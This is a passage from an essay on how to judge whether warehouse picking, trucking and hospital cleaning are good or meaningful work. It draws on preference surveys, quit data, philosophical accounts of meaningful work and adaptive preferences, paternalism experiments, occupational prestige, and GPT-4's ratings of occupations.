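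The average applicant did not want shorter hours either, and would have accepted $6 an hour less for a 40-hour week than for a 20-hour week. An operator who automated half the picking and halved everyone's hours might therefore make the pickers worse off, even if the work is dull.

About a quarter of the applicants were not paying attention to the job descriptions. Suppose 80 percent of attentive applicants prefer the office job at a certain wage, while the inattentive quarter choose at random. The share who choose the office job will be 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50, or 72.5 percent. The random answers pull the result toward 50 percent instead of canceling out, so Mas and Pallais estimated how many applicants were inattentive and corrected for it.

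They also gave similar choices to a nationally representative sample of Americans in an ordinary survey and got very similar values. This suggests that well-designed questions about imaginary jobs can predict what people choose when they apply for real ones. But the applicants were also stating a preference on a form, and none of them had to turn down an actual job offer.

Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, studied a wider range of conditions. They gave 1,815 American workers ten pairs of imaginary jobs, most of them based on the worker's own. The jobs in each pair differed in pay and in two other features. The researchers assumed that a job's appeal is a weighted sum of its features and the logarithm of its wage. If a feature has weight β and the log wage has weight δ, the feature is worth this share of pay:

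1 − e^(−β/δ)

A feature with 0.157 times the weight of the log wage would therefore be worth 14.5 percent of pay. In the published version of the study, moderate rather than heavy physical work was worth that much, according to the University of Oregon (2023). Ten days of paid leave were worth 16.4 percent, and setting one's own schedule was worth 8.9 percent. In the earlier draft, a relaxed pace, independence in how to do the work and frequent chances to benefit the community were each worth about 4 percent.

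Objective accounts of meaningful work emphasize autonomy and social contribution, but workers valued both much less than paid leave or lighter physical work. People with no college education placed almost no value on autonomy, while college graduates valued it at 5.8 percent of pay. This doesn't prove that autonomy matters less to the welfare of less educated workers. They tend to earn less, and people who struggle to pay for food can't afford to give up much income for anything.

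Habit may also affect how much workers value features of a job. Workers in physically heavy jobs placed no value on a job spent mostly sitting, while those who already mostly sat valued it at 16 percent of pay. People may choose jobs that suit them or come to prefer what they know. An expert who sits all day may be especially likely to overestimate how much a picker would value a desk job.

Maestas and colleagues checked these answers against what happened to the same people's jobs over the next three years. Workers who had a good condition and kept it had generally valued it more than those who lost it. For example, those who kept a relaxed pace had valued it at 8.4 percent of pay, and those who lost it at 1.1 percent. Among workers who lacked a condition, those who later gained it had not clearly valued it more than those who didn't. The groups were small, so this may be due to chance,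 but the evidence that the answers are reliable is weakest for the people with the worst conditions.

### Quitting and staying

A picker will usually leave only if she can find a job that is better by enough to outweigh the trouble and expense of moving. Suppose one picker rates her job 4 and the only other job in town 3, so she stays. A picker in another town rates his job 7, gets an offer from a workplace he would rate 9, and leaves. If the adviser took staying as a sign of satisfaction and quitting as a sign of dissatisfaction, it would misjudge both of them.

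Choices reveal more when people have several real options and know about them. When workers have few alternatives, a low quit rate is compatible with almost any level of satisfaction. A high quit rate is also ambiguous, since it may reflect bad conditions in the warehouse or good jobs nearby. The operator would learn more by asking workers who quit where they are going and whether they would have stayed on a different shift.

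Quitting can still help test whether ratings contain any information. If the ratings were meaningless, people who gave low ones would be no more likely than others to leave afterward. Kaiser and Oswald examined this in long-running surveys from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. They used people's job satisfaction in one year to predict whether they would change jobs by the next, and compared the result with a prediction based on facts including household income, education, family circumstances and employer size.

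The table shows how much of the variation in job changes each prediction explained. Both predictions also included age, the year and stable differences between individuals, so satisfaction alone explains less than the figures in the first column.

| Country | Prediction with one satisfaction rating | Prediction with economic and social facts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| United Kingdom | 4.4% | 2.0% |
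| Australia | 20.0% | 18.6% |

The single rating predicted quitting slightly better in all three countries. Most of the variation in quitting remained unexplained, as expected, since quitting also depends on what other jobs exist. The chance of leaving fell fairly steadily as satisfaction rose, so a one-point difference means roughly the same thing along most of the scale. This somewhat supports the common practice of averaging ratings.

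This is good evidence that a change in someone's rating usually reflects a change in how they feel. If a picker who normally answers 7 gives a 4, the operator should take the drop seriously. The evidence is weaker for comparisons between people. Kaiser and Oswald's method removed stable differences between individuals, so it could not detect whether one worker always uses higher numbers than another, or whether years of low expectations have permanently raised someone's answers.

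### What fixed questions leave out

Workers can answer every question accurately and still leave out what matters most to them if nobody asks about it. The truckers who ranked their industry's concerns had no obvious way to say that driving bored them. Belot, Liu and Triantafyllou (2026, *In Their Own Words*) instead asked 500 full-time American workers aged 30 to 55 to write at least 50 words about what they liked best about their jobs, and another 50 about what they liked least. They used the language model GPT-4 to sort the answers into 20 categories.

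People most often liked flexible work arrangements, which appeared in 43 percent of answers, followed by relationships at work, in 39 percent. Relationships were also the most common dislike, at 28 percent, just ahead of pay and benefits at 27 percent. The tasks themselves appeared in 32 percent of answers about likes and 23 percent about dislikes.

Large household surveys cover some of these topics poorly. Belot and colleagues found that the American Community Survey had no questions about satisfaction with any aspect of work, and that the main German survey had questions only about satisfaction with income and leisure time. A comparable British survey covered more, including the work itself and relations with managers. None of the three covered workplace culture. An adviser relying on these surveys could easily overlook a picker's favorite part of the job, such as the people on her shift.

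The aspects of a job that come to mind most easily aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to people, so the researchers also had them rate the importance of each aspect. Of those who mentioned flexibility as something they liked, 89 percent rated it highly important. Of those who mentioned relationships, only 60 percent did.

The percentages are probably too high, because GPT-4 found topics that human readers did not. In a check of 100 answers about what workers liked, it found 86 percent of the topics the researchers had identified, but only 57 percent of the labels it assigned matched theirs. The true number of mentions would then be about two-thirds (0.57/0.86) of GPT-4's count. If the errors were spread evenly across topics, only about 29 percent of workers would have mentioned flexibility. A newer model might sort the answers better.

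The 50-word minimum may also have made contented workers search for complaints. The participants came from an online research panel and held many kinds of jobs, so the ranking is weak evidence about pickers. But the operator could easily use the same method. It could start with open questions, use the answers to write a fixed survey, and have a person check how the AI system sorted those answers.

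### What a larger survey can fix

Larger samples reduce the random error in an average. The typical size of that error is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of the sample size. In the example of selective quitting, the remaining pickers' ratings have a standard deviation of 2. If a company with many warehouses had the same mix of staff, a random sample of 100 would typically miss the staff average by about 0.2 points, and a sample of 10,000 by about 0.02.

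Both samples would be estimating the current pickers' average of 7.0. If the operator wants to know how recruits find the job, the right answer is 5.5, and the larger sample gives the wrong one more precisely. Combining the two kinds of error shows how little the extra 9,900 people help:

- With 100 people, the typical total error is √(1.5² + 0.2²), or about 1.51 points.
- With 10,000 people, it is √(1.5² + 0.02²), or about 1.50 points.

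Larger samples reduce errors from passing moods and from chance in who gets selected. They do not correct errors from misleading labels, fear of the employer, or the absence of people who quit or refused to answer. They also do not provide information on topics the questions left out, or show which of two jobs someone prefers if that person picked at random.

A larger survey also doesn't make any one picker's rating more accurate. To do that, the operator would have to ask the same picker again on other days. Repeated answers would average out the effect of bad shifts, but not the effect of fearing the supervisor every time they answer.

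## When a satisfied worker might be mistaken about the job

Suppose a picker accurately reports in the survey that he is content with his job, and he will still be content next year. The job could be bad for him anyway, either because it affects him in ways he hasn't noticed or because being content isn't enough to make a job good.

Facts can correct the first mistake. The picker may know that lifting can hurt him but not what repetition does to his mind. Yeoman (2014), in *Conceptualising Meaningful Work as a Fundamental Human Need*, reviews research by Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, who followed American working men in the 1970s. Men who thought more flexibly tended to hold more complex jobs, but the jobs also changed how flexibly they thought. Studies in Poland and Japan found much the same. Research on British government office workers linked low control over the job to heart disease,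 whether or not the workers felt they lacked control.

These studies are old, and none was about warehouses. They also describe averages, so they can't show that this picker is becoming less sharp or less healthy. But people may not notice a gradual decline in their thinking or the early stages of heart disease, so his contentment is poor evidence against either. If he hears the evidence and still prefers picking, he is no longer mistaken about the facts. Some philosophers think he could still be wrong to find the work meaningful.

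### The picker and Sisyphus

Althorpe argues that the subjective account of meaningful work leads to the absurd conclusion that Sisyphus has meaningful work as long as he feels that he does. According to Althorpe, Sisyphus's task isn't meaningful however he feels about it, and the same is true of jobs as monotonous as picking and of pointless jobs, such as making mind maps that nobody will see.

Althorpe argues that some people do find such work meaningful, so the subjective account can't be defended by saying that nobody really does. One reason, Althorpe suggests, is that managers encourage the feeling because it makes people more productive and less likely to miss work. Amazon, for example, has called everyone a "team member" and put up giant slogans such as "work hard, have fun, make history." A job can also seem meaningful because the alternatives are worse work or no work, or because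 believing it is meaningful helps someone get through the day.

On Althorpe's view, the feeling is still necessary, because meaningful work has to be meaningful to somebody, but it is not sufficient. The work must also be complex, and it must involve the worker in what it contributes to other people.

The comparison with Sisyphus is a stronger argument against the subjective account than against picking. Althorpe needs only one case of someone finding worthless work meaningful to refute the subjective account, and the mind maps may be such a case. Picking is harder to condemn because it shares the monotony of Sisyphus's task but isn't futile, since the parcels reach someone.

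We can test whether the futility or the monotony of Sisyphus's task matters by removing only the futility. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the stones stayed at the top and Sisyphus used them to build a temple. Tyssedal (2023), in *Work Is Meaningful If There Are Good Reasons to Do It*, argues that this makes the rolling more meaningful if the temple is worth building, although Taylor ultimately disagreed. If Tyssedal is right, much of what seems terrible about Sisyphus's fate is its futility, which warehouse picking doesn't share. Althorpe can still insist that monotony alone makes work meaningless, but a contented picker would dispute that claim, so using the comparison to argue that picking is meaningless comes close to assuming the conclusion.

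The points about management and alternatives explain how people could come to find worthless work meaningful, but they don't show that picking is worthless. Hospitals have slogans too, and nobody infers from them that nursing is meaningless. Still, the slogans are a reason to ask pickers why they find the work meaningful. A picker who can only repeat the slogan provides weaker evidence that the work is meaningful than one who talks about housebound customers who rely on deliveries.

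Althorpe has a separate argument for complexity. Complex work leaves people room to use their own judgment and skill, so they and others can recognize the result as theirs. A mechanic who spends all day tracing an engine fault uses their own abilities to help a stranger, while anyone else could do what a picker does. This is a better argument against picking than the comparison with Sisyphus, but a contribution can be meaningful even if someone else could easily have made it. Most adults can give blood, for example, and donors can reasonably find that meaningful.

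To meet the contribution condition, work must be useful and workers must have some involvement in how it helps people. Althorpe quotes a steelworker who once loaded trucks and got a "tiny satisfaction" from seeing a truck leave full. In the steel mill, he never saw where anything went. A picker who drops items into a bin may not even see the truck. Althorpe suggests that large firms could involve their workers by giving them a say in what the firm produces and for whom, which would be more effective than having managers tell them about their contribution. But in Althorpe's view, even a picker with a say in strategy would not have meaningful work, because the picking would still be too simple.

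Even if Althorpe is right about picking, that isn't enough reason for the operator to buy robots. A job can be good for someone without being meaningful, for instance because it pays the rent, and losing it doesn't give a picker meaningful work. Althorpe takes no position on whether society should provide more meaningful work, and several reforms the paper mentions would improve routine work or share it out, for example by having skilled professionals do some of the cleaning.

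### Rival accounts of meaningful work

Adina Schwartz and Beate Roessler both connect meaningful work with autonomy. Schwartz holds that autonomous people plan their lives and act on those plans, but that routine work gives workers almost no chance to set aims or choose how to pursue them. She also argues that people who do mechanical work for long periods become less able and less inclined to plan the rest of their lives, which fits Kohn and Schooler's findings. Roessler asks whether people choose their work freely, influence how it is done and use their abilities in complex and interesting ways.

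Susan Wolf's account of meaning in life combines feelings with facts, since meaning arises when people are drawn to something worth being drawn to. Andrea Veltman applies a similar idea to work, arguing that it can be meaningful because it develops people's capabilities, supports virtues such as self-respect, serves a useful purpose, or connects with the relationships and values in the rest of their lives. One of these may be enough for a worker who is engaged in the job, so even monotonous work can be meaningful.

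Tyssedal drops the requirement about feelings and holds that work is meaningful to the extent that there are good reasons to do it. The main example is an assembly line in a weapons factory. The work is dull and normally seems meaningless, but it becomes meaningful during a war against someone like Hitler because there are weighty reasons to do it. Friendships with colleagues don't count, because Tyssedal treats them as meaning found at work rather than part of the meaning of the work itself.

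On this account, someone who happily makes useless things is wrong to find the work meaningful, and a refuse collector who feels useless is wrong to think the work isn't meaningful. But Tyssedal does not say in general what counts as a good reason to do a job. Pay alone can't be one, because Tyssedal regards pointless jobs as meaningless even though they pay a wage. The account may also imply, oddly, that a picker's work could become less meaningful without changing at all, because there may be less reason for a person to do it once robots can pick as well as people.

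The table shows how these philosophers' accounts seem to apply to the three trades, given what researchers have found about the jobs. The philosophers did not assess all three.

| Account | Trucking | Hospital cleaning | Picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: Schwartz and Roessler | Meaningful for many owner-operators, who choose their routes and hours; less so for company drivers | Not meaningful as officially described; more so for cleaners who reorganize their work around the ward | Not meaningful |
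| Engagement and value: Wolf and Veltman | Meaningful for drivers who care about the work | Meaningful for cleaners who see themselves as helping patients | Possibly meaningful for an engaged picker who sends people useful things |
| Feeling, complexity and contribution: Althorpe | Possibly meaningful for owner-operators | Possibly meaningful for cleaners who have expanded the job | Not meaningful |
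| Good reasons: Tyssedal | Meaningful if the goods are worth moving | Meaningful, however the cleaner feels | Depends on what is in the parcels |

Picking does not count as meaningful work on two of the four accounts, so an expert who tells the adviser that picking is meaningless should also say which account they are using. Whether trucking or cleaning is meaningful depends on how a particular person does the job, which nobody can tell from the job title.

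Kelly (2020) argues in *An ethical argument for replacing humans with machines in meaningless workplaces* that meaningless work lowers well-being, which gives an ethical reason to automate it. Kelly accepts that this is paternalistic and declines to define meaningless work, reasoning that it fails to contribute to well-being on any accepted definition. But the definition determines who loses their job, since some pickers would keep their jobs under Veltman's account but lose them under Althorpe's.

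### Learning to want less

A lack of options can also distort people's judgment of what is good. The philosopher Jon Elster explained this with Aesop's fable about a fox who jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them, and declares that he has no taste for grapes.

Cholbi (2018), in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, points out that the fox is rational to stop jumping, because trying has no expected value if he has no chance of success, however much he wants the grapes. But he also lowers his opinion of the grapes, although he has learned nothing about how they taste.

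A picker might stop applying for promotion after ten rejections. If she then decides that supervisors must all be miserable, without having learned anything about their work, she is like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An adviser should accept that she no longer wants to apply, but it should not treat her opinion as evidence of what supervising is like.

Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen applied the idea to severe deprivation. Nussbaum's examples include women who stay in abusive marriages because they think abuse is part of a woman's lot, and people who tolerate a lack of clean water. Sen describes people who reject a diagnosis and so go without medical care, and poor people who want only what seems feasible. Unlike the fox, many of these people may never have wanted what they lack, because they were raised not to expect it. Their lack of complaint is weak evidence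 that they are doing well.

These cases are persuasive partly because abuse, dirty water and untreated illness are plainly bad. A dull job is much less clearly bad for someone who likes it. The fact that the worker had few options doesn't prove the job is bad for them, because people with no alternative sometimes come to like things that really are good for them.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on feminist and critical race scholarship to argue that unequal power shapes people's preferences about work and care, so nobody should simply take them at face value. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that AI systems can shape the preferences they observe. It therefore considers not only whether people get what they seem to want but also whether they have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can revise their aims. A picker in a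 town with no other employer may lack meaningful options even if his answers are sincere. The operator should also worry about the adviser's influence, since pickers who learn about the robots only from the adviser may adopt its view of them.

### Is the desire to work itself suspect?

Cholbi goes further than Nussbaum and Sen by applying the idea to the desire to have a job at all. Because people often live under unjust conditions, a critic needs a way to tell desires that injustice has distorted from those that merely arose in an unjust society. Cholbi proposes two signs of distortion. One is that the person finds the alternatives unthinkable, or at least not meant for people like them. The other is underdetermination, meaning the person's opinions about the particulars don't support the overall preference.

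Cholbi thinks the desire to work shows both signs, and he thinks people form it under unjust conditions. Many full-time workers remain poor. Employers monitor their staff and restrict what they can do, and most people have to accept this because they need a wage to live decently. Few can seriously imagine living without work, because their culture treats a job as a duty and a mark of independence. Cholbi concludes that policymakers should give the desire to work less weight than other desires.

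Cholbi cites a 2008 survey as evidence of underdetermination. In it, 51 percent of American workers were satisfied with their jobs as a whole, but fewer than half were "very satisfied" with their hours, training, health benefits, pensions, retirement age or income. Cholbi thinks only powerful social conditioning could make people want work so much while thinking so poorly of its parts.

This evidence is weak because "very satisfied" is a higher standard than "satisfied." Someone fairly satisfied with all six aspects, and with the job as a whole, would fit both figures without being inconsistent. The list also leaves out the tasks and the people, which Belot and colleagues found were among the things workers most often liked. A picker could complain about all six aspects and still enjoy her job because of her friends on the shift. Even someone who dislikes every part of a job can have a good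 reason to want it if the alternative is no income.

The argument is about the desire to work at all, so it applies to professionals as well as cleaners. Cholbi notes that many retirees and lottery winners keep working even though they hardly need the money. A surgeon who can't imagine retiring shows the first sign more clearly than a picker who would happily retire tomorrow. Professionals may well find a life without work harder to imagine than pickers do, since blue-collar workers tend to be less attached to their jobs.

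Cholbi allows that some well-paid, skilled or unionized workers get a fair deal, which weakens the case against their desires. But these workers live in the same work-centered culture as everyone else. An expert who dismisses a cleaner's attachment to work as conditioning should apply the same test to her own career.

The argument doesn't give the operator a reason to dismiss the pickers either. Cholbi wants governments to prepare people gradually for a future with fewer jobs, through shorter working weeks, earlier retirement and benefits that don't depend on having a job. Pickers who lose their jobs before these changes are in place will still need a wage.

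### Defenses of adapted preferences

Cholbi acknowledges that some philosophers, including H. E. Baber and Donald Bruckner, don't think a preference deserves less respect just because it is adaptive. Baber argued in 2007 that many of the people in Nussbaum's examples don't prefer their deprivation, and that they are badly off because they can't get the better options they would choose. Baber added that if someone has really come to like circumstances that others consider bad, satisfying that taste usually makes the person better off.

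Both points apply in the warehouse. A picker who stays because the only other job in town is worse has poor options, not a distorted preference, and taking away his best option would not help him. A picker who has come to love the job would lose something that matters to her if it disappeared, even if she would never have chosen it with more options.

Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own assessment of the preference helps to show which ones. Suppose a man takes a picking job after a factory closes and comes to enjoy the work. If he reflects on how his preference changed and is glad that it did, the closure is no reason for him to give it up. But the same conditions may have shaped his assessment. A woman in an abusive marriage of the kind Nussbaum describes might reflect on her situation and still approve of staying. A person's approval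 is therefore more convincing when they know what the alternatives are like.

In a 2011 book, Serene Khader proposed a narrower test than Cholbi's. It treats a preference as suspect if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that made basic flourishing difficult, and the person would probably change it in better conditions. Basic flourishing is a modest standard that covers things such as adequate food and health. Accepting hunger could meet all three criteria, but liking a dull job that is safe and decently paid would not, because that preference is consistent with basic flourishing.

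Many Amazon workers go short of food, so Khader's test could apply to a picker who thinks skipping meals is just part of life. But the test would cast doubt on her acceptance of hunger, not on her enjoyment of picking, and the obvious remedy is higher pay. Cholbi also cites Khader's view that people can lose such preferences once they see other possibilities. The operator could check whether pickers' preference for their job would last by letting some of them try other work for a month at the same pay, with a guarantee that they can go back. Those who return to picking will have chosen it over an alternative they know.

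### Should anyone promote one ideal of work?

Even if complex work is better for people, a state may be wrong to promote it. Richard Arneson argued in 1987 against a right to meaningful work. Yeoman quotes his complaint that such a right would favor people who want job satisfaction over "equally wise fans" of other goods. One picker may want interesting work, while another would rather have higher pay or an undemanding job that leaves his mind free to write songs. Under the principle of liberal neutrality, the state should not rank these ways of life.

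Yeoman replies that meaningful work is a fundamental need, not just a preference. People need something in this sense if they will suffer serious harm without it, whether or not they want it. Defenders of neutrality often say that people with dull jobs can find meaning elsewhere, such as in their communities. Yeoman doubts that most people can, because work takes up so much of their time and affects their social position. It also affects the mental abilities they bring to everything else, if Kohn and Schooler are right. Yeoman accepts that an especially reflective and capable person might manage it, so the picker who writes songs could be an exception.

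Yeoman would therefore give up strict neutrality but try to keep most of the freedom it protects. Society would organize work so that it doesn't stunt people's abilities, and people could still choose among many kinds of work and ideas of what makes it worthwhile. This answers part of Arneson's objection, because protecting people's abilities is less intrusive than prescribing one kind of good life. But the proposal depends heavily on evidence of harm. A government could require rotation between tasks, much as it limits exposure to noise, if repetitive work clearly damages people's minds, but the case for overriding a contented picker's preference is weak if the damage is slight.

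In *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited* (2009), Arneson reconsidered and argued that the state might have to intervene, for perfectionist or paternalist reasons or out of fairness to people who are worse off. Some people have lived prudently but come to need meaningful work that they can't get, and providing it may be the most sensible way to compensate them. In *Reply to Arneson* (2009), Keat accepted that the state may promote meaningful work, but defended Arneson's 1987 article against one of Arneson's own criticisms of it.

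Arneson's argument about compensation concerns people who are frustrated because they lack meaningful work. It could support offering better jobs to pickers who want them, but not taking jobs away from pickers who are content.

The operator is not a government and has no general duty to be neutral. But if thousands of firms relied on the same AI adviser and it always favored complex work, it could narrow people's choices much as a government policy would.

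### Losses that other activities may not replace

Some philosophers think automation would make people's lives more meaningful in the long run. John Danaher argues that people can get most of the benefits of work from hobbies, volunteering and other activities, without the drawbacks of a job. If so, a contented picker might be wrong to think that losing his job would make his life less meaningful.

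Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that these other sources of meaning exist but argues that people who lose their jobs may be unable to draw on them, for two reasons. Where people judge one another by their jobs, someone who loses a job may also lose self-respect and the main way of contributing to society. People also build commitments and identities over many years, and they can't simply transfer them to whatever else is available.

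Scripter gives the example of a sudden switch to self-driving long-haul trucks. Drivers who strongly identify with life on the road would lose a source of meaning as well as their income. They might agree that playing music is worthwhile but still be unable to make it matter to them as trucking did. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack," and the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a role or skill, a "meaning wipe."

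Drivers who move to another carrier are still truckers, but they could no longer be truckers if the occupation disappeared. Severance pay or a basic income could replace their wages but not their occupation.

Scripter argues philosophically and does not estimate how many people would suffer such a loss. There may be far fewer of them than jobs at risk, since many workers regard their work as just a job. Scripter also accepts that people can develop new identities, though some never do. The speed of the change matters too, because a driver close to retirement may never feel the effects of one that takes 20 years.

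The loss can be severe even if the attachment began as an adaptive preference. A driver may have taken up trucking because there was no other work nearby, but after 30 years it may be part of his identity. Scripter makes this point partly by extending Cholbi's later work on grief to the loss of a career. In that work, Cholbi explains grief as a response to losing someone around whom a person has built an identity. In an essay on work, Cholbi also warns that the decline of jobs could cause widespread distress and urges policymakers to soften it. A government could therefore stop treating full employment as a goal and still owe a good deal of care to people who lose work they love.

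The same reasoning applies to a picker who has built much of his life around the warehouse. Althorpe may be right that the picker's work was never meaningful in the philosopher's sense, but losing it could still make his life less meaningful. The operator could avoid much of that loss by letting current pickers stay until they choose to leave and using robots instead of new recruits.

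## How well outsiders and language models judge other people's jobs

An *outside judgment* is an assessment of a job by a person who doesn't do it, such as an expert, a policymaker or a developer, or by an AI model. The experts who call order picking mindless have not had to lower their expectations or worry about what a supervisor will think of their answers. But they may never have picked an order, and their own tastes may influence their judgment.

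### Mill's test

Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all of the people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. These people must also be capable of enjoying both. If this test is applied to jobs, neither an economist who has never cleaned a hospital ward nor a cleaner who has never worked in an office is qualified to compare cleaning with office work.

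Viscelli, the sociologist who used to drive trucks, is the kind of judge Mill had in mind. So is an accountant who cleaned offices for several years. A student who cleans for one summer is a weaker judge, because a job feels different when you know it ends in September.

Pew and Gallup group people by their current job, so their published results don't show what someone who has been both a cleaner and an accountant thinks of each job. The closest evidence comes from truck drivers. Most owner-operators expect that they would be less satisfied as company drivers, but few company drivers who used to be owner-operators reported a fall in satisfaction. However, these drivers had probably chosen to switch.

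The same problem would affect a comparison of picking with office work. Suppose 40 people have moved from picking to an office and 10 have moved the other way, and that 80 percent of each group prefer their current job. Then 34 of the 50 prefer office work. If 40 had moved into picking and 10 out of it, 34 would prefer picking. The result depends on which way people moved, which depends partly on pay and on which jobs were available. The operator should therefore look at each group's answers separately and ask which work people would choose at the same pay and hours.

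Mill's test can also become circular. Mill knew that some people who have experienced higher pleasures give them up, and he suggested that they had lost the capacity to enjoy them, sometimes because their jobs didn't use it. A defender of complex work could likewise say that an accountant who is happier after becoming a picker has lost the capacity to enjoy complex work. If only people who prefer complex work count as competent judges, the test will always favor complex work.

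In *Needs, creativity and care*, Reeves and Sinnicks (2023) acknowledge that attempts to rank activities tend to be circular and can look like an arbitrary belief that one's own preferences are superior. They still think some work really is better, and suggest asking what job we would want our children to do. But parents also want their children to be safe, well paid and respected, so a mother who hopes her son won't become a picker may be thinking of the wages.

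### An experiment on restricting other people's choices

In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2020), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels studied how people decide what is good for strangers. In 2018, at a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants acted as "choice architects," who decided which options another participant, the chooser, could have.

Each option paid one amount that day and another six months later. One menu offered €0 now and €15 later, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later, so taking more money early meant getting less overall. The architects gained nothing from restricting the menu. They could also advise against an option without removing it, so those who removed one were doing more than expressing an opinion.

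The architects removed the least patient option 32.7 percent of the time, the middle one 11.6 percent and the most patient one 5.1 percent. About 38 percent never removed an option. When architects restricted a menu, they said in 65 percent of cases that the restriction made the chooser better off, so most restrictions seem to have been well meant.

The architects took some account of choosers' feelings. They were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and often regretted their decisions than with people who were impatient and happy about it. But the difference was small. On average, they lowered the most a chooser could take early by €0.31, on a menu where the maximum was €5.

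The architects' own preferences mattered more. A few days earlier, they had made similar choices between early and late payments for themselves. Among those who ever restricted a menu, the most patient architects set a limit about €1 lower than the least patient. So the architects steered choosers toward what they would want for themselves. If they had mainly been protecting others from weaknesses they saw in themselves, the least patient would have been the strictest.

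The architects also overestimated how much other people resembled them. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.27 more early than the most patient architects expected. Patient architects were therefore more likely to underestimate how many people their restrictions would affect. In the most patient quarter, 29.5 percent did so, compared with 9 percent in the least patient quarter. Telling architects how people had chosen did not reduce how much they projected their own preferences onto others.

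If experts judge jobs in the same way, those who enjoy solving problems will tend to think that pickers need problems to solve, and may assume that most pickers secretly agree. Showing these experts the pickers' survey might soften their recommendations without changing how they judge jobs.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about jobs. The participants were students dividing small sums of money, and Ambuehl and colleagues did not test doctors, policymakers or others who make such decisions professionally. A warehouse expert also knows things about the work that the architects could not know about the choosers. In the experiment, patience looked sensible because it earned extra euros, but a picker's choice between boredom and a free mind has no equivalent of that money.

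However, the pattern extended beyond the laboratory task. Stricter architects were more likely to support taxes on alcohol and tobacco. Smokers in Germany were less likely than non-smokers to support a tobacco tax in Switzerland, even though they would probably not have paid it. The researchers also cite studies in which professional advisers steered clients toward the options the advisers chose for themselves.

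An adviser could check for projection by asking each expert what kind of job they would want. If the experts who want quiet, predictable work rate picking as fine and those who want challenges rate it as terrible, their ratings mostly reflect their own tastes.

### Prestige and bias

Experts may also confuse how good a job is with how much people respect it. *Occupational prestige* is how highly people in general regard an occupation. It differs from both job satisfaction and usefulness.

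*Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom* (2024) reports a survey of 2,429 people. About half rated occupations for prestige and the other half for social value (perceived usefulness), both from 0 to 100. Cardiologists scored about 82 on both. Lifeguards scored 57 for prestige and 69 for social value, while people who train chatbots to converse scored 33 and 29. These ratings don't measure whether people in those occupations like their jobs.

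Low prestige is a poor guide to how meaningful workers find their work. A Chinese list of occupations in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) gives babysitters a prestige score of 9.7 and warehouse hands 14.7, both at the bottom of the ranking. Yet in Britain, caring and leisure workers found their work more meaningful than any other group did. Comparing two different countries is loose evidence, but it suggests that people can look down on work that the workers themselves value highly.

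Judgments of work may also carry biases about who does it. Reeves and Sinnicks, for example, say that society systematically undervalues women's work. One common explanation is that people see calming a frightened patient as something women do naturally rather than as a skill. Employers then pay little for it, which makes the work look simple.

Class can distort judgments in a similar way. Someone with a degree and a desk job can easily imagine what they would lose by becoming a picker, but may find it harder to imagine what a picker would lose by moving to a desk, such as physical activity or being able to forget about work after a shift.

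In *A technological construction of society*, Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2025) used the British survey to examine how the raters' backgrounds affected their answers. They compared two groups with very different views, white women aged 55 and over and non-white men of the same age. The men gave higher prestige scores than the women did to all 20 occupations the women ranked lowest, and lower scores to 19 of the 20 the women ranked highest.

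Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because the jobs one group scores most extremely tend to get less extreme scores from another group. But the men also gave relatively high scores to many service and manual jobs, and relatively low ones to professional and managerial jobs. Only a fifth of these men were born in the UK, so they may have known more people in the jobs that migrants often take. The comparison doesn't show which group was right, but it does show that an operator could get a different judgment of picking by choosing a different panel.

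### What outsiders can know better

Outsiders have an advantage when facts about a job are hard to learn by doing it. Suppose ten years of picking raises the risk of a serious knee problem from 10 to 15 percent. A picker could not discover this from experience, since most of her colleagues would have healthy knees and many of those with bad knees would have had them anyway. A researcher who compares thousands of pickers with similar people in other jobs could find the difference.

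Outsiders may also know more about conditions at other employers. A driver at a large truckload carrier may think that unpredictable weeks are part of trucking, while an analyst who has seen the turnover figures knows that private fleets keep their drivers far longer. The warehouse operator may know that the robots will create technician jobs that no picker has seen advertised, so a picker who says she would rather keep picking than do anything else has not considered them.

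Coming changes in demand are harder to judge, because outsiders can also be wrong about them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two sets of estimates of which occupations computers could automate. The occupations most exposed in Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates tended to have less satisfied workers, who were also less likely to say their work made the world a better place. The occupations most exposed in newer estimates, which cover language models, had slightly more satisfied workers, though the relationship was weak.

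Someone who left a dull job for a more satisfying one after reading the 2013 forecast may not be any safer from automation. Neither estimate measures what employers will do, and a job's exposure to language models is a poor guide to whether lifting boxes will be automated. An adviser that warns pickers about falling demand should therefore say how old the forecast is and what kind of automation it covers.

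The operator can give pickers all this information before asking for their views. But an expert who knows about knees and technician jobs can't infer from that how much a particular picker minds repetition.

### How language models rate occupations

An AI adviser is an outsider too. It has never had a job, and it has learned about picking largely from what people have written, including people who have never picked. If those people look down on the work, a model could reproduce that attitude.

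Gmyrek and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to answer as an average UK resident and had it rate 580 job titles and other roles 50 times each. Its average ratings correlated with the British respondents' ratings at 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value, so it ranked occupations much as people did.

The scores themselves were less accurate. GPT-4's social value ratings averaged 63.5, while people's averaged 48.9. It rated chatbot trainers at 60.5 for social value, about twice the human figure. It rated lifeguards' prestige 12 points lower than people did, perhaps because it put too much weight on formal qualifications. Its social value rankings also matched people's less closely for machine operators and assemblers, a group that includes truck drivers, with a correlation of 0.75.

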